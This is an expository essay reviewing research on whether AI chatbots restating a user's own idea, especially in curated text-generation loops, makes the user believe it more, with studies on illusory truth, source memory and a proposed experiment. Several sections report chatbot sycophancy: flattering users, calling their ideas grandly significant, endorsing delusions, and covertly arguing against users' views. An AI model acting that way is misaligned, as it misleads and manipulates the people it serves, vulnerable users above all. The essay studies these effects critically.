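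The setting can make people more likely to mistake where an idea came from. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments in which these mistakes depended on perceptual similarity, distraction and the situation in which people tried to remember. A curated loop puts the user's words and the model's into one document, usually in the same typeface and often in the same style.

### Who remembers what the AI wrote?

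*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested people's memory of work they had done with a chatbot. The 184 participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For those, they could paste in the chatbot's text and delete parts of it, but could not type their own.

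About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", then answered the same question about the wording. The table shows the rates of correct answers predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
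|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

The second row is the closest match to a model rewording a user's idea. In these cases, participants wrongly attributed their own idea to work with AI more than a third of the time. The third row shows the opposite error, where participants who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered it as theirs.

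Both patterns make sense if people judge where an idea came from by how the sentence is written. Participants saw only the finished sentence, without the keywords they had entered, and 58 percent mentioned writing style as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that participants remembered the source of an idea for only 39 percent of the items they recognised, and guessed for the rest.

Participants did not notice how unreliable their memory was. When they came up with the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, their confidence about the idea's source averaged 80 out of 100 and was unrelated to whether they were right. When they had done all the work themselves, their confidence was only slightly higher, at 85, and they were somewhat more confident when they were right.

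"With AI support" is a vague answer, though. Someone might choose it for their own idea because they remember that a chatbot was involved, without thinking that the chatbot came up with it. Participants also worked on 40 ideas they had produced on request. The person with the street-light theory has one main idea and cares about it, so they would probably remember better where it came from.

The experiment did not measure whether participants believed their ideas, so it can't show whether forgetting an idea's source makes the idea more convincing. Koger's thesis found no such link. People do forget which ideas were theirs, but it is still a guess that they then count a restatement as independent support.

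### The feeling of having known all along

Repetition can also lead people to mistake something they have just read for something they have known for years. In *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024) ran four experiments with 773 people in total. Participants read trivia statements and later saw a mix of old and new ones. They indicated whether they had known each statement before the experiment, rather than whether it was true. They claimed to have known repeated statements more often than new ones, and they also came up with sources for this knowledge.

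Repetition even made people more likely to say they had already known that a false statement was false. The feeling of knowledge can therefore support rejecting a claim as well as accepting it. Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that this feeling may help explain why the illusory truth effect is so robust, since people may take a repeated statement for an established fact.

This mistake would be harder to spot with one's own idea. In the experiment, repetition could not have added to what participants knew beforehand, so any extra claims of prior knowledge must be wrong. The user did have the street-light theory before the session, but only as a guess. After a dozen restatements, "I suspected the lights" could turn into "I knew it was the lights", perhaps with a vague memory of reading about it in an article. Nobody seems to have tested this with participants' own ideas.

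### When being heard makes people less extreme

Hearing your own views reflected back does not always harden them. In 2017, Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro reported four laboratory experiments on how the quality of listening affects a speaker's attitudes. Speakers who were listened to attentively and without judgement became more aware of contradictions in their views, and their attitudes became less extreme. The researchers argue that such listening makes speakers less anxious, so they feel less need to defend themselves.

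Attentive listeners often paraphrase. Counsellors, for example, often rephrase a client's words to check that they have understood. But good listeners also pay attention, stay patient and avoid judging the speaker, so these experiments cannot show what paraphrase does by itself. They also concern human listeners, whose opinion of the speaker may matter more than a model's reply.

What the other person does with the idea may explain the contrast with Brauer and colleagues. In the group discussions, members used each other's arguments to support a position they shared. A good listener isn't arguing for a position and can restate the speaker's doubts along with the claim. For example, the restatement "You suspect the lights, but you're still wondering about the pesticide" keeps the alternative in view.

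A model could generate either kind of continuation. But in a curated loop the user picks which ones to keep, and someone fond of the street-light theory may well discard those that mention the pesticide.

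## How often does a person in a curated loop read their own idea back?

Nobody seems to have counted how often a person in a curated loop reads their own idea back. The closest figure comes from people who said chatbots had harmed them. On average, about 36 percent of the messages they received restated something they had said. This is probably an overestimate. A curated loop also differs from a chat in ways that change the count. For example, a person who reads five continuations at each step might read their own idea about five times as often as someone who reads one reply, but their belief in it should rise much less than five times as much.

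### Restatements in chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. About half of the logs included a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, so some of these users were reading a chatbot's responses to their own ideas.

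The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. The code "reflective summary" covers chatbot messages that restate what the user has said, often condensed or reworded. It excludes summaries that the user asked for and interpretations that add much new content. One qualifying message began "You've essentially outlined a system that" and then described the user's own magnetic energy device. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10 on each code. A message counted as a reflective summary only if it scored 9 or 10 on that code.

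Moore and colleagues report reflective summaries in 36.3 percent of chatbot messages, the same figure as in the summary of the version published at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. According to the paper's detailed results, this is the average of the 19 users' individual rates, so a user with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. The language model flagged 78,264 messages in total, which would be about 40 percent of chatbot messages if chatbots wrote half of the messages in the logs.

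Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased and extended a user's idea, then told the user that they were unique or that the idea had grand implications. For example, one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The researchers do not say how often this happened. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of messages, and praised or encouraged the user in 65 percent. A message can be counted in more than one category, so these figures do not show how many restatements came without praise. If users became surer of their ideas, the restatements may not have been the reason.

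### How accurate is the count?

To test how well the language model coded messages, Moore and colleagues had seven people check 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three of them rating each message. The model agreed with the majority of the raters 77.9 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. Kappa among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.61.

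The model did worse on reflective summaries. It flagged nine of the 20 test messages, but at least two of the three raters agreed with it on only three of those nine. All three raters gave the same answer for 18 of the 20 messages. If only a third of the flagged messages in the full logs were restatements, the true rate would be about 12 percent instead of 36. Because that third comes from only nine messages, the same calculation gives a range of about 3 to 25 percent.

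The raters may also have missed some restatements. In one case, a user asked whether someone in a story was talking about a script reading, and the chatbot said yes and described the moment again. All three raters said this was not a reflective summary, but the researchers suspect that the model was right to flag it as one.

The code is also both too broad and too narrow for counting how often one particular idea comes back in a curated loop. It includes restatements of anything the user said, such as a complaint about work, and leaves out text that the chatbot does not address to the user. A line about the lamps in a beekeeper's notebook would therefore not count, even though it restates the user's theory.

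Finally, the sample cannot show what happens to most users. The people in it sought help or attracted press attention because something had gone wrong, and most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Newer models in the same conversations

A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer models still restate users' ideas. The study gave other models excerpts of up to 20 messages from these conversations and had each model reply to every user message in turn. For each reply, the model saw the original conversation up to that point, not its own earlier replies. Another language model then coded the new replies.

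The researchers measured the rate of reflective summaries using 50 excerpts from 14 users. It ranged from 3.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to 33.6 percent for Grok 4.20, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 27.1 percent. The rate in the original replies was 75.2 percent. The researchers had picked these excerpts because they contained reflective summaries, so none of these figures is an estimate for ordinary conversations.

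GPT-4o produced most of the original replies across the study, but its rate was only 21.7 percent when the researchers ran it again. Selection probably explains much of the drop, since excerpts picked for an unusually high rate will tend to have a lower one the second time. Moore and colleagues add that the original chatbots may have had extra instructions, or memories of earlier conversations, that the replay left out.

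The results for OpenAI's larger models also show that restatement does not always fall when other forms of agreement do.

| Model | Restates the user | Praises or encourages the user | Endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.1% | 64.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 88.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.2% | 86.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.0% | 61.7% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o but restated the user's words more often, with the rate rising from 13 to 30 percent. That rise may not be reliable, because each column uses a different set of excerpts and the coding of restatements has the weakness described above. Still, there is no sign that developers removed restatement when they made their models less likely to endorse false beliefs. They may have had no reason to, since a model can restate a claim in order to question it.

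No one seems to have published a rate of restatement for ordinary conversations. Both of these studies looked only at chat assistants, so they don't provide a rate for base models either. A base model might restate less because it is continuing a document rather than answering someone, or more if the document keeps returning to one theme.

### How choosing changes the count

A person in a curated loop reads several continuations to choose one, whereas a chat user usually reads one reply to each message. Each continuation that restates the person's idea is an exposure, even if they discard it. Someone who rejects four passages about the street lights because the writing is dull has still read about the street lights four times.

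Chat users can also discard replies. ChatGPT lets them ask for a new reply to the same message and stores the alternatives as branches of a tree. Moore and colleagues analyzed only one branch of each conversation, so they did not count restatements that a user read and then replaced. This makes little difference in a chat with few replacements, but in a curated loop the same method would leave out most of what a person reads.

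Some discarded passages may not strengthen the user's belief in the idea. A user might reject a continuation because it makes the theory sound silly, and the laboratory evidence suggests that repetition does not make a claim more believable when people have a cue that it is false. People also skim, and may reject a passage after four words, before they reach the idea. When janus generated a hundred continuations at once, reading them all closely would have taken a long time.

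The chosen passage stays in the document, where the user may reread it when checking how the next continuation fits. The model also generates all later continuations from text that includes the passage. If the passage restates the theory about the lights, the theory now appears twice in the document, which could make further restatements more likely.

Chat logs provide some evidence of this kind of carry-over. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to logs from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, to estimate how strongly each side's messages influenced later ones and how quickly that influence faded. Chatbots' earlier messages had a strong and stable influence on their own later messages, which tended to keep delusions going over long stretches of conversation. The study measured delusional content, not restatement, and its users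 did not choose among continuations. In a curated loop, the user can break the pattern by picking a passage that changes the subject, or reinforce it by picking one that continues the same idea.

### An illustrative count

Suppose a session has 20 steps, and 36 percent of the passages restate the user's main idea. These are assumptions for the sake of an example, not measurements of a real session. The expected number of restatements the user reads is:

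readings = steps × passages per step × restatement rate

A person would read their own idea back about 7 times with one reply per step (20 × 1 × 0.36) and 36 times with five continuations per step (20 × 5 × 0.36).

The user's taste does not affect how many restatements they read for the first time, as long as the rate stays the same, but it strongly affects how many they keep. If they choose at random, about 7 of the document's 20 passages will be restatements. If they always choose a restatement when there is one, about 18 will be, because the chance that at least one of five continuations is a restatement is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89 percent. This assumes that the five continuations vary independently. Continuations of the same text may resemble each other, and then there would be more steps with no restatement to choose.

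Rereading could add far more. If the user rereads every passage they have kept before each new step, they will reread passages 190 times over the session (1 + 2 + … + 19). If 36 percent of those rereadings are of restatements, they add about 68 readings to the original 36. If the user rereads only the most recent passage before each step, that adds about 7. Chat users can also scroll up and reread, but rereading is a more natural part of working on a document.

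### From readings to belief

The logarithmic curve that Hassan and Barber fitted to their first experiment gives a rough estimate of the extra readings' effect. It predicts that truth ratings rise by 0.34 × ln(n + 1) points on a six-point scale after n exposures. The predicted rise is 0.71 points after seven exposures and 1.23 after 36, so about five times as many readings produce about 1.7 times the rise.

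Those figures start from zero exposures, but the user has already thought about the idea and typed it. If they have had p exposures before the session, the predicted rise from n more is:

rise = 0.34 × ln((p + n + 1) / (p + 1))

| Exposures before the session | Rise after 7 readings | Rise after 36 readings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.5 |

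Earlier exposures make both rises smaller but bring their ratio closer to five. A person who has been thinking about the street lights for a year would gain little from either kind of session, but most of their gain in the loop would come from the additional continuations.

The curve may also exaggerate the effect of many readings. Thirty-six exposures is more than the 27 that Hassan and Barber tested, and ratings had almost stopped rising before the 27th.

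Because the curve flattens, an error in the restatement rate causes a proportionally smaller error in the predicted rise. If the true rate is 12 percent, the user in the loop reads 12 restatements instead of 36. For a new idea, the predicted rise then falls from 1.23 points to 0.87, a drop of less than a third.

The user also reads passages that support other explanations. Suppose that 10 percent of continuations blame a pesticide for the bee losses. The user would read about the pesticide twice in the chat and ten times in the loop, and repetition should make that explanation seem truer too. If both ideas were new to the user, the curve predicts that the street lights would end up further ahead by 0.33 points in the chat and 0.41 points in the loop. Reading five continuations instead of one therefore adds very little to the favourite theory's lead. Rereading could add more, because a user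 who discards the passages about the pesticide will reread only those about the lights.

### The assumptions behind the example

The restatement rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from troubled conversations with chat assistants and the coding may have inflated it. The example also assumes that this rate stays constant. In tests of GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues found no clear effect of conversation length on overall sycophancy, a category that includes reflective summaries. But they did not report restatement separately, and the rate may differ in a document that a user has been steering for hours.

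The calculation also assumes that every restatement is about the same idea, that the user reads each one properly, and that a reworded version counts as much as an exact copy. The headline experiments give some support to the last assumption. If half of the restatements were about other ideas, the user in the loop would read their theory 18 times instead of 36.

Using the curve means treating the user's theory like the trivia statements in laboratory studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* explains that researchers choose those statements to be ambiguous or neutral, whereas a user's theory may seem very likely or very unlikely to the user from the start.

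The example also assumes that restatements close together in one session work like repetitions in the laboratory. Hassan and Barber used 50 different statements and asked for truth ratings a week later. In a curated loop, someone may read several versions of one idea within a minute and judge it straight away. The short delay could make the effect larger, since *The Trajectory of Truth* found the biggest effect in the immediate test. But versions read one after another might add less to the effect than separate encounters.

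If all the restatements at one step counted as a single exposure, the 36 readings would amount to about 18 exposures, one for each step with at least one restatement. The predicted rise for a new idea would then be 1.00 points instead of 1.23. If the whole session counted as one exposure, the rise would be 0.24 points for both the chat and the loop, so reading the extra continuations would make no difference.

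## Has repetition by an AI been shown to raise belief?

No experiment seems to have tested whether people believe a claim more after an AI merely restates it. In many trials, a chatbot discusses a person's views and researchers then measure the person's belief or confidence, which often rises. But the chatbot almost always also agrees with the person or supplies facts and arguments. The predicted rise of 1.23 points after 36 readings is therefore still based on trivia experiments without AI.

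### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Several trials concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot tended to affirm what the person had done, and the other did not. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right", or 25 percent higher. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply, and the gaps were 43 and 62 percent.

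These gaps don't show how much the affirming replies raised anyone's confidence, because every participant got either an affirming or a critical reply. In the imagined conflicts, the critical reply agreed with a Reddit forum's verdict that the person was in the wrong. It may have lowered ratings as much as the affirming reply raised them. A reply that takes someone's side usually gives reasons too, so the experiments probably varied endorsement and elaboration together.

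*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a self-diagnosis and an AI then confirmed or contradicted it. Their confidence rose after confirmation but barely fell after contradiction, partly because many people switched to the AI's diagnosis and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own. A self-diagnosis is a conjecture, like the theory about street lights and bees, but the AI's confirmation endorsed it instead of only restating it.

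A more agreeable AI does not always make people more confident. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no added instructions. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between the versions.

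With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The version without instructions was also fairly agreeable. In separate tests, it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. Since everyone had a conversation, the rise in confidence may have little to do with the model and could come from participants stating their own views, as in the experiments by Downing and colleagues.

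Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6 percent for the version without instructions. However, the evidence for an overall difference between versions was weaker after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they had run.

### Facts or validation?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, came closer to separating the factors involved. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions, while a control group chatted about cats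 and dogs. The second experiment used a newer model and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning chatbots made them less extreme and less certain.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic and others only validated the person's view. People became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

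This is the most informative result so far for someone in a curated loop, because a chatbot can hardly validate a view without mentioning it. People who got only validation probably read some restatements of their own opinions along with praise, which seems to have shifted their views less than facts did. But the researchers were not studying restatement, the chats were short, and most people had probably gone over their opinion on gun control many times already.

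Other experiments also point to elaboration. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. The AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, and several lines of evidence indicated that their advantage came from how much information they could deliver quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

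Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical argument about agreeable chatbots with the number-sequence task. The 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became, on average, 5.4 points more confident in their guessed rule between the first round and the third (d = 0.24). The changes had a standard deviation of 22.7 points, so if they followed a bell curve, about four in ten people became less confident. The chatbot elaborated on people's guesses with misleading examples.

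### Conversations that made people less extreme

An agreeable chatbot can also leave people less extreme than they would have been without it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after chatting with an AI. The ordinary chatbot raised 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

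Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive choices further apart. Instructing the chatbot to be more agreeable weakened its moderating effect, but still did not make choices reliably more extreme than no chat at all. Presumably the few opposing arguments it gave were often ones the user had not thought of.

Confidence still rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The chatbot also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. A user's certainty after a session is poor evidence that the model has entrenched their first idea, because the conversation may have changed their decision and made them surer of the new one.

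Conlon and Schwardmann point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The effects on attitudes came from chatbots that the researchers had told to agree or disagree, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

Even such instructions don't always work. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their stated political views, weaken them, or discuss something else. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the study found no sign that the model could increase it. A model arguing for what someone already thinks presumably restates it, so this result is weak evidence against a large effect of restatement on established opinions. It is even weaker evidence about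 a theory that someone formed an hour ago.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that AI dialogues in line with people's own attitudes reduced opinion polarization compared with writing an essay without an AI (d = 0.43). Some of that difference might come from the essay, since arguing for a view in writing could make people hold it more strongly.

### Repeated exposure to an AI's message

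Most of these trials involve one conversation, whereas a person may return to the same idea with the same chatbot for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

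Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Scattered exposure to a chatbot's arguments evidently does not add up to a large effect by itself, at least when users have not asked for an argument.

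However, the number of exposures may have been small. Many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and someone who raised it twice in eight weeks had only two conversations in which the chatbot could argue. In a curated loop, the user brings up the idea and keeps the conversation on it, so they could conceivably read it 36 times in an afternoon.

The experiment also provides little evidence about repetition of the user's own view, because the chatbot argued for the opposite one. Users could resist it with the reasons they already had for their position. A user who suggested that the street lights are harming the bees has nothing to resist when the chatbot repeats the idea. Their belief may also have less room to rise, because they are already inclined to believe it. Velez and colleagues measured how far attitudes moved in response to arguments, so the messages included elaboration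 that a pure restatement would lack.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied repeated contact with an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for a particular answer. When nobody told participants the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a model that was always right.

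Each discussion was about a different question, so participants met the same adviser repeatedly but not the same claim. In some conditions, the model gave only a one-line hint stating which answer was supposedly correct, and this was much less persuasive than a conversation. A bare restatement of a user's idea may also be much less persuasive than a conversation, especially because it doesn't assert that the idea is correct.

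A conversation can also distort what people remember. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more than the summary did.

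Repetition is one possible reason, since a chatbot can return to the same false detail several times. But people also have to respond to a chatbot, which may make them think harder about what it tells them. The experiment therefore shows that a conversational format can matter, but not that repetition was the cause. It also measured memory of an article, and the false details were new information rather than restatements of the reader's own ideas.

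### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate the participants. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested whether four models react to repetition as people do. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

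In separate runs, the models rated how true, important, interesting or positive the statements were. Comparing these ratings distinguishes the illusory truth effect from mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things more highly. If repetition raised all four ratings about equally, the effect would not be specific to truth. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings of 100 statements. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

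| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Google's Gemma clearly showed an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, with the largest rise in importance. Llama rated them slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less positive. Repetition did not reliably change the truth ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano but lowered the model's interest ratings. An older OpenAI model showed a clear illusory truth effect in a 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues, so even models from one company differ.

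Gemma may also resemble people less than its average suggests. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line for each model that predicts the rating of a repeated statement, r′, from the rating it gets when it is new, r:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

The offset is the effect of repetition on a statement that starts at the midpoint, 4, and the tilt is how much that effect changes for each point the starting rating is above 4. For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt −0.37 in one version of the experiment. A statement rated 6 would therefore rise to about 6.1, and one rated 2 to about 3.6. In the experiment by Lacassagne and colleagues, repetition barely changed people's ratings of highly implausible claims, so a simulation that used Gemma might greatly exaggerate how convincing an odd theory becomes.

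The many ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Each model answered almost identically when the researchers reran the same feed, so three runs of a feed provide little more information than one. The other posts in the feed also explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself did. All four models are small, and larger ones might respond differently.

Simulating a curated loop with these models could produce a strong effect with Gemma and none with GPT-5-nano. The simulation wouldn't show which model was closer to a human user, so researchers would need data from people first. Researchers can use simulated users to prepare a study, for example to find ambiguous instructions or a supposed paraphrase that has changed a claim, but not to estimate how much people's beliefs will change.

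The results are evidence about the models themselves. By the end of a long session, the street-light theory will have appeared in the text many times. If the user then asks a model like Gemma whether the theory is plausible, those repetitions might raise the rating it gives, and the user could mistake that rating for an independent assessment. The experiment did not test a user's own theory, so this is only a possibility.

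### An experiment on restatement alone

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, has most of what a direct test needs. Participants described a belief, and a model restated it. They rated the belief before and after a conversation with GPT-5.2, a single message from it, or a chat about an unrelated topic such as firefighters. Because the model restated every participant's belief, comparing the groups cannot show what effect the restatement had. A direct test would also need a random selection of ideas that nobody restates.

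Participants could begin by writing 18 one-sentence conjectures, each answering a question such as "Why might fewer children in your area walk to school?" The questions should have factual answers that participants don't know. Eighteen is a lot, but the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study produced 40 ideas. Participants in the new study would then say how likely each conjecture is to be true, from 0 to 100 percent.

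A computer would randomly assign three conjectures to each of six conditions, because people choosing for themselves would probably return to the ideas they already liked.

| Condition | Apparent writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | – | – |
| Reread | The participant | Original |
| Restated | An AI model | Original |
| Restated | An AI model | New |
| Restated | Another person | Original |
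| Restated | Another person | New |

A few days later, participants would read each conjecture three times, except those in the first condition, and rate how interesting it is. In the "new wording" conditions, they would see three different paraphrases. Between sessions, the researchers could check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning and any "perhaps" or "might", and adds no reasons or praise.

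The text should be the same whether it is labelled as coming from a model or a person, because a difference in style could be mistaken for an effect of the speaker. Cheng and colleagues kept the text the same in one of their experiments and found that the label made no significant difference to the effect of sycophantic replies. Participants should also know that both the model and the person had to restate every sentence they received, so that a restatement does not look like approval. Some of the labels would be false, so the researchers would have to tell participants this afterwards.

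Participants would then rate how true each of the 18 conjectures is on a six-point scale. This scale would differ from the one in the first session to make it harder to copy earlier answers, but the researchers could still use the first ratings to adjust for how plausible each idea seemed at the start. Participants would next write down each conjecture from memory, which would show whether they remembered "perhaps the lights" as "the lights". A month later, they would rate the conjectures again and say who first thought of each one. The researchers could then test whether people who forget that an idea was theirs also find it more convincing.

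If belief in the reread conjectures rises as much as belief in those a model restates word for word, an apparent outside voice adds nothing, and users could get the same effect by rereading their own notes. Comparing the reread conjectures with those left alone shows the effect of rereading one's own idea.

Participants should also read six conjectures by a stranger, three of them repeatedly and three only in the final test, to check whether the experiment can detect the ordinary illusory truth effect. Without this check, finding that repetition didn't raise people's belief in their own ideas could mean either that it has little effect on such beliefs or that the procedure was too weak.

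### How many participants would it need?

A difference of 0.1 points on the six-point scale is a reasonable target. In Pillai and Fazio's headline experiments, three exposures raised truth ratings by about 0.2 points. Participants here would already have had two exposures to each conjecture, one from writing it and one from rating it. If the effect follows a logarithmic curve, three more exposures would add about 0.1 points, half as much as three exposures to something new.

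Pillai and Fazio's first two experiments had 262 and 229 participants. The confidence interval in the first implies that the difference between two conditions varied across participants with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With that much variation, 229 people give an 86 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, and 262 give a 90 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance, the required number is:

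n = 10.5 × SD² / D²

SD is that standard deviation, and D is the difference to detect. The 10.5 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and the 90 percent chance of success.

Those participants rated 12 headlines in each condition. Participants here would rate only three conjectures, so their average ratings would be much noisier. If most of the variation comes from differences between individual items, having a quarter as many items makes SD² four times as large, raising it from 0.25 to 1. The required number of participants then rises from about 262 to 1,050. Recruiting 1,300 would allow for one in five dropping out between sessions.

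This number would be too low if people's ratings of their own conjectures vary more than their ratings of headlines, which researchers could check with a pilot study. It would be too high if the first ratings predict the later ones well, because researchers could then remove much of the noise.

Even with 1,050 participants, the experiment could miss a small difference between original and new wording. Combining the model and person conditions would give six conjectures in each wording per participant, and a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 points. If restatement adds only 0.1 points in total, rewording would have to remove most of that before the experiment could reliably detect the loss. Exact and reworded headlines differed by 0.03 points, and detecting a difference that small would take nearly 6,000 people.

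## What weakens the effect?

In several experiments, the illusory truth effect was weaker when people judged a statement's accuracy as they first read it, or when they were told beforehand that some of the statements were false. Both measures act at or before the first exposure. Someone with their own theory, for example about street lights and bees, has already had that exposure by the time a model restates it. No experiment seems to have tested either measure on people's own ideas, so any benefit to this person can only be inferred.

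### Judging accuracy on first reading

*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four experiments in which some participants rated how interesting statements were when they first read them, and others rated how true they were. Everyone then judged the truth of these statements and new ones. The analysis covered only false statements. Some, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", contradicted well-known facts, and others contradicted obscure facts, such as who the 21st US president was.

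The third experiment had 68 students and the fourth had 89. A quiz at the end showed which facts each student knew. The table shows how many points repetition added to truth ratings on a six-point scale.

| First task | Delay before the test | Student knew the fact | Student did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | None | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Rate truth | None | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Rate interest | Two days | +0.20 | +0.14 |
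| Rate truth | Two days | −0.09 | +0.17 |

Judging truth first removed the effect when students knew the fact (the two negative values could be due to chance), but it made no difference when they didn't. Brashier and colleagues think judging truth prompts people to search their memory for what they know. A person who doesn't know what is harming the bees would have no relevant knowledge to find.

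In other experiments, the effect was weaker when people judged a claim's truth on first reading it. In the second experiment in the same paper, repetition made participants 12 percentage points more likely to call an obscure falsehood true if they had first rated how interesting it was, but only 5 points more likely if they had first rated its truth. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) used claims about invented brands, which nobody could have known to be true or false. Repetition made the claims seem truer to 527 people who had simply read them, but had no reliable effect on 519 people who had judged their truth. These were two separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to read or judge, but the materials and recruitment panel were the same.

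Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier judgment of a statement and rely on that instead of on fluency. This protection should fade as people forget the judgment. The researchers tested their participants after about a minute of arithmetic, and they cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect returned after a week.

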